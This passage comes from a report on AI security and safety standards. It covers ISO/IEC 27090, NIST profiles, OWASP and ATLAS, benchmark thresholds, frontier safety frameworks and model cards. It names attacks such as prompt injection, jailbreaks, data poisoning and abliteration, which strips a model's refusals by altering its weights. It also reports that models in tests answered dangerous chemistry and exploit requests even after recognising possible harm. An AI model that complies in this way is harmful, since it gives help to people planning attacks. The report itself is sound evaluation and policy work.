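The end-of-life provisions fit openly shared models even less well. If the laboratory retires the chat model, it can delete its own data and configuration, but the copies held by the fine-tuner, the reposter and the shop will keep working. Another provision requires secure disposal when a Developer transfers or shares ownership of a model, so that security problems do not pass from one system to the next. Publishing weights passes on any security problems in them, but it is unclear from the text whether an open release counts as sharing ownership.

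### ISO/IEC 27090

SC 27, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for information security, began work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022. The published standard has three main clauses, according to IsecT's (2026) commentary, *ISO/IEC 27090*. They cover how information security applies to AI, how an AI system can be compromised, and the mitigations, including how they affect one another. One annex matches attacks to life-cycle stages and to the assets at risk. The other annexes cover federated machine learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data, and AI versions of conventional attacks.

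The standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model stealing and prompt injection. It also covers output injection, which IsecT groups with prompt injection as an attack on systems already in use. Each threat has about a page that describes it and its possible consequences and gives advice on detecting and mitigating it.

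EN 304 223 is organised by stage and role, so the shop can use it to find out what it must do. ISO/IEC 27090 is organised by attack, so it is more useful to an engineer who wants to understand how prompt injection works and how to detect it. The two would work well together. Because ISO/IEC 27090 is only guidance, it would not help much on its own if a customer wanted proof that a supplier had taken particular measures.

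IsecT identifies two main limits. First, the standard mainly covers deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely disregards accidents, design flaws, bugs and insiders. Second, it addresses threats that concern the owner of an AI system, not harm to users or third parties. Suppose a fraudster downloads the laboratory's chat model and uses it to write scam messages. The fraudster has not poisoned, stolen or tricked anything, and the scam harms third parties rather than the laboratory, so the case is outside the standard's main concern.

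The focus on owners suits open-weight models poorly, although it is reasonable in a security standard because an organisation will usually pay to protect its own assets. Model stealing hardly matters to a laboratory that gives its weights away, but misuse by people who download them matters a great deal. The standard does cover attacks on the shop's tool, because it applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it.

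### NIST's profile for software developers

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a general guide to writing secure software. SP 800-218A is a profile that adapts it to generative AI and to "dual-use foundation models", large models that people could use for harmful as well as useful purposes. NIST says the profile identifies the model artifacts that are critical for security and sets out good practices for securing them.

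Software security teams control who can change source code and check each version before release. Because a model is mostly data, they would have to extend these controls beyond code. That could mean restricting who can replace a laboratory's saved weights and recording who added each batch of training data.

NIST wants to link SP 800-218A to SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security and privacy controls, if it has the resources. The link would let a company that already uses the catalogue see which of its existing controls protect a model and which others it needs to add.

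### The control overlays

An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, adjusted for a particular situation. NIST started a project to write overlays for AI in 2025 under the name COSAiS, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project COSIS, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, to follow the executive order on terminology. The planned use cases are:

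- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers.

The project page listed an outline for the predictive case only, which NIST had issued for a workshop in January 2026. In this outline, NIST (2026) describes how it builds an overlay. It first matches the attacks in AI 100-2 to controls in the catalogue. It then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, and tailors the selected controls to the use case. Under the control on least privilege, for example, an organisation would give users, services, models and data pipelines only the access they need. Each entry would also list the life-cycle stage it applies to and the identifiers of the relevant attacks.

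The controls proposed for the predictive overlay include provenance and component authenticity, which matter to anyone who downloads a model. However, the outline assumes an organisation that already has a cybersecurity programme and has implemented NIST's baseline controls for moderate-impact systems. Someone fine-tuning a model alone would almost certainly not meet this condition, though a bank might.

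The project is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June 2026, but the project page showed no draft on 20 October. NIST plans to produce the overlay for generative AI after the predictive one, and the one for developers after that. It hopes to complete the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

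### The Cyber AI Profile

A separate NIST project adapts the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk, to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025. The draft has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It is broader than EN 304 223, which deals only with protecting AI. For example, a company that has never built or bought a model could still use the third area to prepare for AI-written phishing e-mails.

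NIST planned to follow the preliminary draft with an initial public draft in 2026. It closed comments on the preliminary draft in January and held three online working sessions in April and May to discuss the profile's contents, technical detail and usability. The project's page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no newer draft. NIST's finished guidance on securing generative models therefore includes SP 800-218A and AI 100-2, but no overlay or cybersecurity profile.

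### Lists for practitioners

Security teams also use shorter, more practical lists from outside the standards bodies. The best known come from OWASP, a non-profit security community, and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks prompt injection first. It also lists disclosure of sensitive information, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, and leakage of the system prompt. *Excessive agency* covers systems that have more freedom to act than they need, and *unbounded consumption* includes attacks that run up the bill of whoever pays for a model. The shop's developers could go through the list in an afternoon and notice, for example, that their tool can read every customer's orders when it needs only those of the customer in the conversation.

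MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) catalogues attackers' techniques in finer detail and gives each a code. It has separate entries for prompt injection, jailbreaks, extraction of the system prompt and *cost harvesting*, in which an attacker drives up the cost of running a service. Testers could use the codes to report which techniques they tried against the shop's tool, so another team could repeat the tests.

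ETSI's EN 304 223 refers readers to OWASP's AI Exchange, an online collection of guidance, for further advice on ten of the standard's thirteen principles, and to ATLAS's mitigations on five. Conformity does not require following either.

### How well the documents cover the threats

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and laws against six security goals for models sold as cloud services. The first three goals are to keep the model and application secret, protect users' and training data, and make the model follow its rules. The fourth, *service integrity*, means that customers get the model they paid for and are billed honestly, and that model files do nothing beyond their stated function. The last two are to keep the service available at a bounded cost and make outputs and models traceable.

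They rated a document as covering a goal if it lists concrete threats or requirements for that goal, and as "partly" covering it if it deals with the goal only through general governance or under a neighbouring category. Documents with specific lists therefore rate higher. The ratings do not measure whether anyone follows a document or whether its measures work.

Zhou and colleagues found specific entries in both OWASP's Top 10 and ATLAS for secrecy, data protection, behaviour, and availability and cost. Except for traceability, ISO/IEC 42001 addressed each goal only at the level of the management system. NIST's risk framework and Generative AI Profile, rated together, covered data protection, behaviour and traceability, but only partly covered the model's secrecy and did not list abuse of computing resources as a risk. Zhou and colleagues rated the EU AI Act "partly" on the first three goals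 because the relevant articles apply only to high-risk systems and to general-purpose models with systemic risk.

The documents all leave a gap in service integrity. Several address malicious components from suppliers, but none requires that customers be able to verify which model answered a request or how many tokens it used (tokens are the units of text for which providers charge). This gap directly affects open models. In mid-2024, researchers tested nine companies that offered four of Meta's Llama models as a service. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the outputs differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released.

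Zhou and colleagues did not rate EN 304 223 or ISO/IEC 27090. By their rule, the ETSI standard's provision on hashes would help with only part of service integrity. The shop could check the hash of a model file it downloads, but if it paid a hosting company to run the model, it would never see the file. Their survey also leaves out safety against attacks that require changing an open-weight model's weights, so it offers little on fine-tuners and reposters.

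Research has similar gaps. Only 7 of the 120 studies covered service integrity, compared with 53 that covered behaviour. None of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues evaluated was designed against an attacker in the supply chain. Standards writers looking for tested measures against tampered models would find few in this literature.

The table below matches the main attacks to the documents and adds a row for tampered model files. Codes beginning with LLM are from OWASP's Top 10 and those beginning with AML.T are from ATLAS, as Zhou and colleagues cite them.

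| Attack | NIST AI 100-2 | ETSI EN 304 223 | ISO/IEC 27090 | OWASP and ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Document the origin of public training data ("shall"); include poisoning in threat modelling ("should") | Covered | LLM04 |
| Tampered model files | NISTAML.051, as model poisoning | Follow supply chain processes and release hashes ("shall") | Covered, as model poisoning | LLM03, AML.T0010 |
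| Model extraction | NISTAML.031, under predictive AI | Limit attacks through an API ("shall"); check what outputs reveal about the model ("should") | Covered, as model stealing | LLM10, AML.T0024 |
| Training data extraction | NISTAML.037 and NISTAML.038 | Protect sensitive training data from unauthorised access ("shall"); check what outputs reveal about it ("should") | Covers two related attacks, membership inference and model inversion | LLM02, AML.T0057 |
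| Evasion | NISTAML.022, under predictive AI | General duty to withstand adversarial attacks ("shall") | Covered | No entry among those cited |
| Direct prompt injection | NISTAML.018 | Not named; general duty to withstand adversarial attacks ("shall") | Covered, as prompt injection | LLM01, AML.T0051 |
| Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | Named only in the introduction; general duty to withstand adversarial attacks ("shall") | Covered, as prompt injection | LLM01, AML.T0051 |

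## Do any standards say how safe a model's behaviour must be?

Very few standards specify how safe a model's behaviour must be. The clearest example is GB/T 45654-2025, a Chinese national standard that includes pass rates for a model's answers. Most other documents describe how to test, provide a shared test without a pass mark, or leave each developer to choose its own limit.

### Why safety is hard to put into numbers

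A security tester can often tell whether an attack worked by checking, for example, whether the attacker read a customer's order record. But deciding whether a model's answer is unsafe requires judging who might use it and for what.

Chemistry shows the difficulty. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. Scale AI wrote it with NIST's centre for testing advanced AI (CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026). Scale's research lead gave the example of protein synthesis, where the same process could produce a useful or harmful material.

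Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions. They were typically right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Their ratings of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from those of experts, and they usually answered even when they had recognised a possible harmful use. Models did not refuse more often as risk rose and benefit fell, contrary to what Scale had expected. A passing score is hard to define here because a correct answer helps a student as much as someone planning a poisoning. Scale's head of policy left the choice of a passing score to the government.

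The same model can also answer the same question differently, because it normally picks its words partly at random. Suppose the laboratory's chat model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt 2% of the time. A tester who tries the prompt once will probably record a pass, but a user who tries it 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting a dangerous answer at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

Small changes in a test's set-up can also change the scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on an open-weight model from a Chinese company, notes that scores on mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt the developer recommended. CAISI also tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on a well-known programming test, probably because it uses different system prompts, supporting software and limits on the length of the work. These tests measure ability, but scores on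 a safety test could vary in the same way.

Good results in a test may not carry over to real use. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, warns that a system can do well in one setting and worse in another where people interact with it differently. It also notes that developers seldom know how resellers and customers will use their model, and that customers, who do know how they will use it, lack the developer's technical insight.

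### Standards for how to test

NIST's outline covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and much of its value comes from separating the four terms. *Evaluation*, the broadest, means determining how far something meets a set of criteria. *Testing* is evaluation by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. *Verification* checks a product against its specification, and *validation* checks it against its intended use.

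In the running example, the laboratory could verify that its chat model refuses 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, if that was its design goal. Only the online shop could validate the customer service tool, for instance by checking that it deals with angry customers without abusing them.

The planned standard would have evaluators document what they could not measure, how uncertain their results are and why they chose their methods. It would not define what result is good enough or prescribe particular tests, because according to NIST "the field is developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization". On 30 July 2026 NIST still listed only the outline. Once a full draft exists, NIST will submit it to the American committee that deals with SC 42, which might not take it up.

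SC 42 is developing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, with the subcommittee for software testing. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST listed two parts on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. An agreed method is needed because people in AI use the term inconsistently, as NIST notes in its outline. One company might hire specialists for a month and another might run a script overnight, and both could report that they had red-teamed their model. A standard method would make their reports comparable, but a buyer would still have to decide how many successful attacks are too many.

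Several newer documents also concern method:

- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, on running language models through fixed sets of questions. Comments closed on 31 March 2026.
- AI 800-3 covers the statistics of such tests. NIST demonstrated its approach on 22 models and three benchmarks.
- NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft four-stage method by which an organisation builds an assessment around its own objectives.
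- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments on a draft about *uplift*, the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do. The comment period runs until 22 February 2027.

The statistical work matters for any future threshold because a rule that demanded 95% acceptable answers would have to specify whether it meant the score on the test questions or the true rate across the many similar questions users might ask. A model that answers 190 of 200 safety questions acceptably scores 95% on the test, but if those 200 are a sample of the similar questions, its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 92% to 98%.

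Governments have been cautious about agreeing on how to interpret evaluation results. A practice document from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, excludes interpretation from its scope, along with red-teaming.

### AILuminate, a shared test with grades

MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, went further in December 2024 with version 1.0 of AILuminate. The test covers twelve hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice, such as medical or legal. MLCommons wrote 12,000 prompts for practice and kept another 12,000 hidden for the official test. A group of evaluator models then checks whether each answer breaks the rules for the hazard being tested.

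Four of the five grades depend on a comparison with a reference system, which MLCommons built from the results of two small open-weight models that did well on the test. The table applies the rule to 12,000 prompts, assuming the reference gives 360 violating answers (3%).

| Grade | Rule | Violating answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of answers | 0–11 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's rate | 12–179 |
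| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's rate | 180–540 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 and up to 3 times the reference's rate | 541–1,080 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's rate | 1,081 or more |

If the laboratory's chat model gave 150 violating answers, its rate would be 1.25%, or 0.42 times the reference's, so it would earn Very Good. If the fine-tuner's version gave 450, three times as many, it would still earn Good. If MLCommons replaced the reference with a better one that gave 240 violating answers, the laboratory's unchanged model would drop to Good, because 150 is 0.63 times 240.

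A relative scale has the advantage that expectations can rise as models improve. But it only compares a model with other models, so it doesn't establish whether 150 violations are acceptable. An overall grade can also hide which kinds of violations occurred. Most people would worry more about 150 violations involving weapons than 150 involving defamation.

In the first results, no system earned Excellent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B were among those graded Very Good, OpenAI's GPT-4o earned Good and the open model OLMo earned Poor. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the grades are little use to a buyer today. The main test also uses ordinary prompts without jailbreaks. MLCommons released an early version of a separate jailbreak test in October 2025.

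### China's pass rates

GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. The 2024 document set these figures:

| What the provider checks | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
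| Answers to questions that cover 31 listed risks | A bank of 2,000 questions, with 1,000 sampled for a test | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of 500, with 300 sampled | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | A bank of 500, with 300 sampled | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, inspected by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

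Pairing the two refusal tests is sensible because it stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. Such a model would score perfectly on the first test but fail the second.

The figures are less strict than they look because each provider assembles its own question banks. The document sets the risks to cover and the number of questions, but two providers could both report 90% on banks of very different difficulty. Chance also matters, because a model that would answer 89% of all such questions acceptably has roughly a one in six chance of reaching 90% on a random sample of 1,000.

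The list of risks also shows that what counts as safe varies between countries. Its first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights, which foreign regulators would recognise more readily. A standards committee elsewhere could use the same method of fixed question banks and pass rates, but it would need a different list of risks and probably different questions in each language.

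### Limits that developers set for themselves

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a Safety and Security chapter for developers of the most capable models. Companies sign the code voluntarily, as one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The chapter deals with severe, large-scale risks more than with the everyday hazards that AILuminate covers.

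A developer that signs must write a framework for managing these risks and apply it to each model. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. It then tests the model, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withholding it.

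Suppose the laboratory defined a tier for cyberattacks as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. If the chat model did this in tests, the laboratory would need stronger safeguards before releasing it. Another signatory could set its tier lower, at the ability to break into a poorly defended network. The code requires both to justify their choice in more detail than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but it sets no common threshold.

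Several companies have published similar documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's defines "critical capability levels", and Anthropic's ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI's April 2025 version has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

These thresholds describe what a model can do, and the developer then judges whether its safeguards are enough. That makes sense for rare catastrophes, where nobody can wait for enough failures to measure a rate. But whoever runs the evaluation has much room to interpret words such as "meaningful", so NIST's draft on uplift could become important. Developers can also change their own rules, as OpenAI reserved the right to do in 2025 if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

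### The US order of June 2026

The US government now has its own secret threshold. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

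The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It expressly rules out using this to create a mandatory licence for publishing or distributing models. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, President Trump had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier. According to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose the document or the testing metrics. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

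The order does not forbid public evaluation. It does not mention CAISI and gives NIST only a consulting role in the classified process. But officials carrying out the order told CAISI to pause its public reports in the meantime, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

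CAISI published again on 17 July, when it released its findings on GLM-5.2. NIST later posted items on GLM-5.3, a newer model from the same company, and also published cyber results for Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. But on 13 August a Democratic congressman still asked in a letter why the White House had reportedly blocked CAISI from publishing assessments (Khanna, 2026). The reports published over the summer focused on Chinese open-weight models but included scores for American ones as a comparison.

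The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, while the agencies make the final decision. This would improve the decisions, but a company wanting to download a model would still not learn the threshold or whether the model met it.

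### Is it too early for numbers?

NIST's case for waiting is that the science is still immature. When it announced AI 800-2, it described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". If a committee takes years to agree on a figure, new models could easily make it irrelevant before it is published. A published test also loses value once developers can train on it. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test without improving in general. A bad threshold could also do harm if developers tuned their models to pass it and neglected hazards it didn't cover.

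The case against waiting is that a method standard, like ISO/IEC 42001, would not distinguish a laboratory that tolerates its model complying with 30% of dangerous requests from one that tolerates 1%. Taylor (2026), who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that powerful systems need consistent checks against public, interpretable safety benchmarks.

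NIST's position is not entirely settled. In its March presentation, NIST listed methods and metrics for testing among the topics that are urgent and ready for standardisation, and it again described them as urgent in a further report. Yet its planned standard will not focus on specific methods.

The risk of test questions leaking is manageable. MLCommons hides its official prompts, Scale held back the DualChem data, and a NIST programme described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* uses blind test data. A standard could publish its hazards, grading rules and required rates while an independent body kept the questions secret and replaced them regularly. The US order also keeps the threshold secret, which isn't necessary to protect the questions.

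The argument for waiting is strongest for broad claims, such as that a model is "safe" or will never help with a cyberattack, and weak for narrow behaviour that testers can already count. A rule could require a chat model to refuse at least a stated share of plainly dangerous requests and no more than a stated share of harmless ones. Such a rule would be imperfect, but China's figures show that it can be written, and it would also catch the laboratory with the 30% limit. It would need an expiry date, and a margin for chance so that a model could not pass on a lucky sample.

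### Results for hosted services and for downloaded weights

Any threshold also has to specify whether it applies to the model alone or to the model together with its host's protections. A company that hosts a model can screen users' requests, block dangerous answers and close accounts, but these protections don't come with the weights.

| Instrument | What it fixes | Who decides what is safe enough | Does a result apply to downloaded weights? |
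|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's testing outline and ISO/IEC 42119 | Concepts and methods | Whoever commissions the test | Only if the tester used those weights without the host's filters |
| AILuminate | Prompts and grades | The buyer | Yes for entries listed as bare models; not for hosted systems |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Risks and pass rates | The standard | Generally not, because it covers a provider's service |
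| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | How to set and apply risk tiers | The developer | Partly; the developer must consider how it releases the model |
| Frontier safety frameworks | The company's own thresholds | The developer | Results on ability largely do; results that rely on filters or account checks do not |
| US order of June 2026 | A secret threshold for cyber capability | The NSA director | Probably for ability, but the order sets no test of safeguards |

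CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, so its results describe what a user of the files would get. For the safeguard tests, it used the American models as they are offered to the public, including any filters the companies had configured. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than the American models, but some of that gap may come from the filters rather than the models themselves. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's own hosted service could give different results.

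The cyber results depended heavily on the form of the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks where it worked step by step on exploiting a software flaw. A pass rate based only on those 30 requests would have made the model look safer than it was.

CAISI treats its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only what they could achieve by prompting. It did not test any model changed by *abliteration*, in which someone with the weights alters them to remove refusals. It also ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per weight instead of the original 16, and checked the effect of this quantisation by reproducing the developer's science and mathematics scores. Those scores do not measure refusals, so a person who downloads the 16-bit files, or a smaller 4-bit copy, cannot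 assume that the safeguard results still hold.

Some developers now treat the release of weights as a separate decision. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety, according to Baptista and Chen. It had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is included in the released weights, and fine-tuning can undo it. The delay gave defenders some time, but open models are only a short time behind closed ones. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

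A threshold for open weights would therefore have to specify an attack on the weights. A tester could fine-tune the model on a fixed number of harmful examples, within a fixed budget, and then measure how often it still refuses harmful requests. The EU code comes closest to setting such a threshold. It lists fine-tuning among the attacks that safeguards should withstand, but leaves the developer to set the budget and the acceptable refusal rate.

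## What must be disclosed about a model and its output?

Anyone who downloads open weights can run new tests on them, but cannot tell from the weights where the training data came from, what the developer built the model for or who will fix it. Users must get this information from the publisher, usually through a model card. NIST has drafted a standard for the contents of such cards, and EU law already requires some disclosures. Separate rules in the EU and China require marks that identify a model's output as AI-generated.

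### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Each card would run to a page or two and have nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" meant the groups of people, instruments and conditions for which a model might perform differently. One sample card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates by age and gender.

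The format suits a model with one task, such as a smile detector, which is either right or wrong about each photograph. A chat model has no single task, so developers of large models began publishing longer documents called *system cards*, which usually describe a model together with its safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long and compared an early version of the model with the launched version, which OpenAI had trained to refuse more harmful requests. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, from May 2025, had more than 100 pages.

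System cards contain far more about risks than the 2018 format did, but often less about how the developer made the model. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, hardware or training data.

### Additions from Red Hat's researchers

Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that users now ask questions the 2018 format does not answer. They would add or change four fields:

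- *Intent and use* would state how people should use the model, as well as who should use it and for what. In their example, the publisher of an image model promises pictures that are safe for children and free of demographic bias.
- *Scope* would list known problems that the publisher cannot fix or does not intend to fix.
- *Evaluation data* would name any testing framework the publisher used and give the results in a nested structure.
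- *Governance* would explain how the publisher produced the model and how users can engage with it.

An optional list of references could point to a safety audit or an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's parts.

They want all the main fields, old and new, to be compulsory and machine-readable. A company's deployment tools could then block any model whose card lacked safety results. Outsiders could also test a precise promise about intended use. A publisher could still weaken that promise with a broad scope statement, such as the one for a model "with no protections", but the online shop in the running example could at least read the exclusion before choosing the model.

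### NIST's template

NIST's draft, AI 300-1, has many more fields but makes few of them compulsory. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides one template for datasets and another for models. The model template has eight main headings, called root fields. The draft also includes a stricter version, the default profile.

| Root field | What it covers | Base template | Default model profile |
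|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying descriptors | Name, version, developer, source | Required | Required |
| 2. Intended use | Tasks, fields of application, limitations | Optional | Recommended |
| 3. Usage rights and restrictions | Licence, payments, rightsholders | Optional | Required if outsiders can access the model under specific terms; otherwise recommended |
| 4. Design | Architecture, expected inputs and outputs | Optional | Recommended |
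| 5. Training | Training method and data | Optional | Recommended |
| 6. Evaluation | Tests, results, analyses of risk | Optional | Recommended |
| 7. Maintenance and monitoring | Updates, incidents, retirement | Optional | Recommended |
| 8. Governance | The organisation's policies and practices | Recommended | Recommended |

The base template's only firm requirement about content is that the identifying descriptors must let a reader tell whether a given model is the one the card describes. Its other rules mostly require a publisher to put each piece of information under the right heading and leave out unrelated material. A card that gave only a model's name, version and file hash could therefore conform. NIST kept the template loose so that it would fit every kind of model and organisation.

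Any interested party can write a *profile*, a stricter version of the base template for a particular industry, type of model, level of risk or region. A profile can add fields and make optional ones required, but it cannot relax anything in the template. A publisher who claims conformity must state whether the card follows the base template or a named profile. Buyers should check which one it follows, because a profile may require much more disclosure.

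### What the default profile adds

The default profile divides the root fields into dozens of smaller ones. The identifying descriptors must include a short description of the model and a version number for the card itself, since a publisher may correct the card without changing the model. The profile also recommends a contact point, a version identifier and a release date for models that outsiders can access. Under intended use, publishers should warn of tasks that people are likely to try but that the model is technically unsuited for.

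For training, the profile recommends a separate entry for each dataset and each stage at which the developer used it. If the developer cannot disclose a dataset, the card should still describe the characteristics readers are likely to need. For evaluation, the profile recommends reporting results on established benchmarks and noting which tests ran automatically and which relied on people. Details of outside evaluators are optional.

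The draft recommends a risk analysis if someone has publicly documented harm and traced it to the model or a similar one. The default profile for datasets *requires* an analysis in the equivalent case. The draft does not explain why the analysis is only recommended for models.

Under maintenance, publishers should explain how they monitor the model and number its versions. They should also include incident reports if the model was in use before they issued the current card. Under governance, the profile recommends describing how the publisher checked the card's accuracy, which may include who reviewed it and when.

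Two optional fields are very important for openly shared models. *Lineage* records which earlier models a model derives from and how, and *cryptographic signature* helps users check the files. A fine-tuner could follow the default profile without mentioning the laboratory's model they started from, unless its licence required credit. A model hub could fix this by writing its own profile for modified models that requires both fields.

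NIST advises publishers to limit what they disclose. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that test results can help attackers as well as customers, and that details of a dataset can expose the people in it. Longer cards are also harder to read and keep up to date. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that publishers leave out private and proprietary information, but a company that wants to conceal its training data can easily use that advice as a justification.

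### Why the draft leaves out systems

AI 300-1 covers a model's architecture and parameters but excludes the filters that developers often supply with it. Amironesei and Dunietz say the filters are excluded because practices for documenting whole systems are less mature and because NIST found no principled way to include some components without including all of them.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, objected when NIST made the same choice in an earlier outline. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact. It had found several research frameworks for documenting systems, and it asked NIST to at least mark the subject as future work.

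The July draft does call it future work, and the draft addresses some of CDT's other points. CDT complained that governance was a minimal section labelled "out of scope", and it is now one of the two root fields that the base template requires or recommends. CDT also asked NIST to clarify "robustness", which can mean resistance to attack or steady performance under different conditions, and the default profile now covers both. The draft still has no dedicated field for whether the test questions appeared in the training data. CDT wanted developers to disclose this because such overlap can inflate scores.

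Both sides have a point, but about different users. A card for the model alone describes everything that a person who downloads the weights receives. A customer of the online shop uses a whole system, and could not learn from even a perfect model card that the tool can open other people's orders.

ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard that SC 42 published in 2025, is a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system, including its context, models and datasets. It provides common names for kinds of information, whereas NIST's template is a form to fill in. The shop could use the taxonomy to decide what to tell customers, auditors and its own staff.

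### From zero draft to standard

AI 300-1 is one of two documents in NIST's pilot of zero drafts. NIST first asks for views on a topic, then releases a concept paper or outline, and finally revises a full draft in response to comments. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) gave 16 September 2026 as the deadline for comments on this draft. The draft still lacked an introduction, a machine-readable example and an annex on how it relates to other ISO/IEC standards on AI.

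AI 300-1 is still a draft framework. NIST plans to submit the final text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would have to propose it as a new project and SC 42 would have to accept it, after which other countries could change any part of it. NIST does not intend to maintain its own version.

### A card for the fine-tuned model

The fine-tuner in the running example could write a useful card in less than a page. The card below uses NIST's headings and invented details.

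| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | RetailChat 1.0, released 3 March 2026. Text in, text out; 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits. Fine-tuned from version 2.1 of the laboratory's chat model. Hash of the weights file attached. Card version 1. |
| Intended use | Answers questions in English about orders, returns and products. Unsuitable for medical, legal or credit advice. |
| Usage rights and restrictions | The laboratory's licence applies, including its rule on attribution. |
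| Design | Same architecture as the laboratory's model; see its card. |
| Training | 40,000 customer service conversations from one retailer, 2023–2025, with names removed. For earlier training data, see the laboratory's card. |
| Evaluation | Refused 91% of 500 plainly dangerous requests. The laboratory's model refused 99% of the same set. No tests of quantised copies. |
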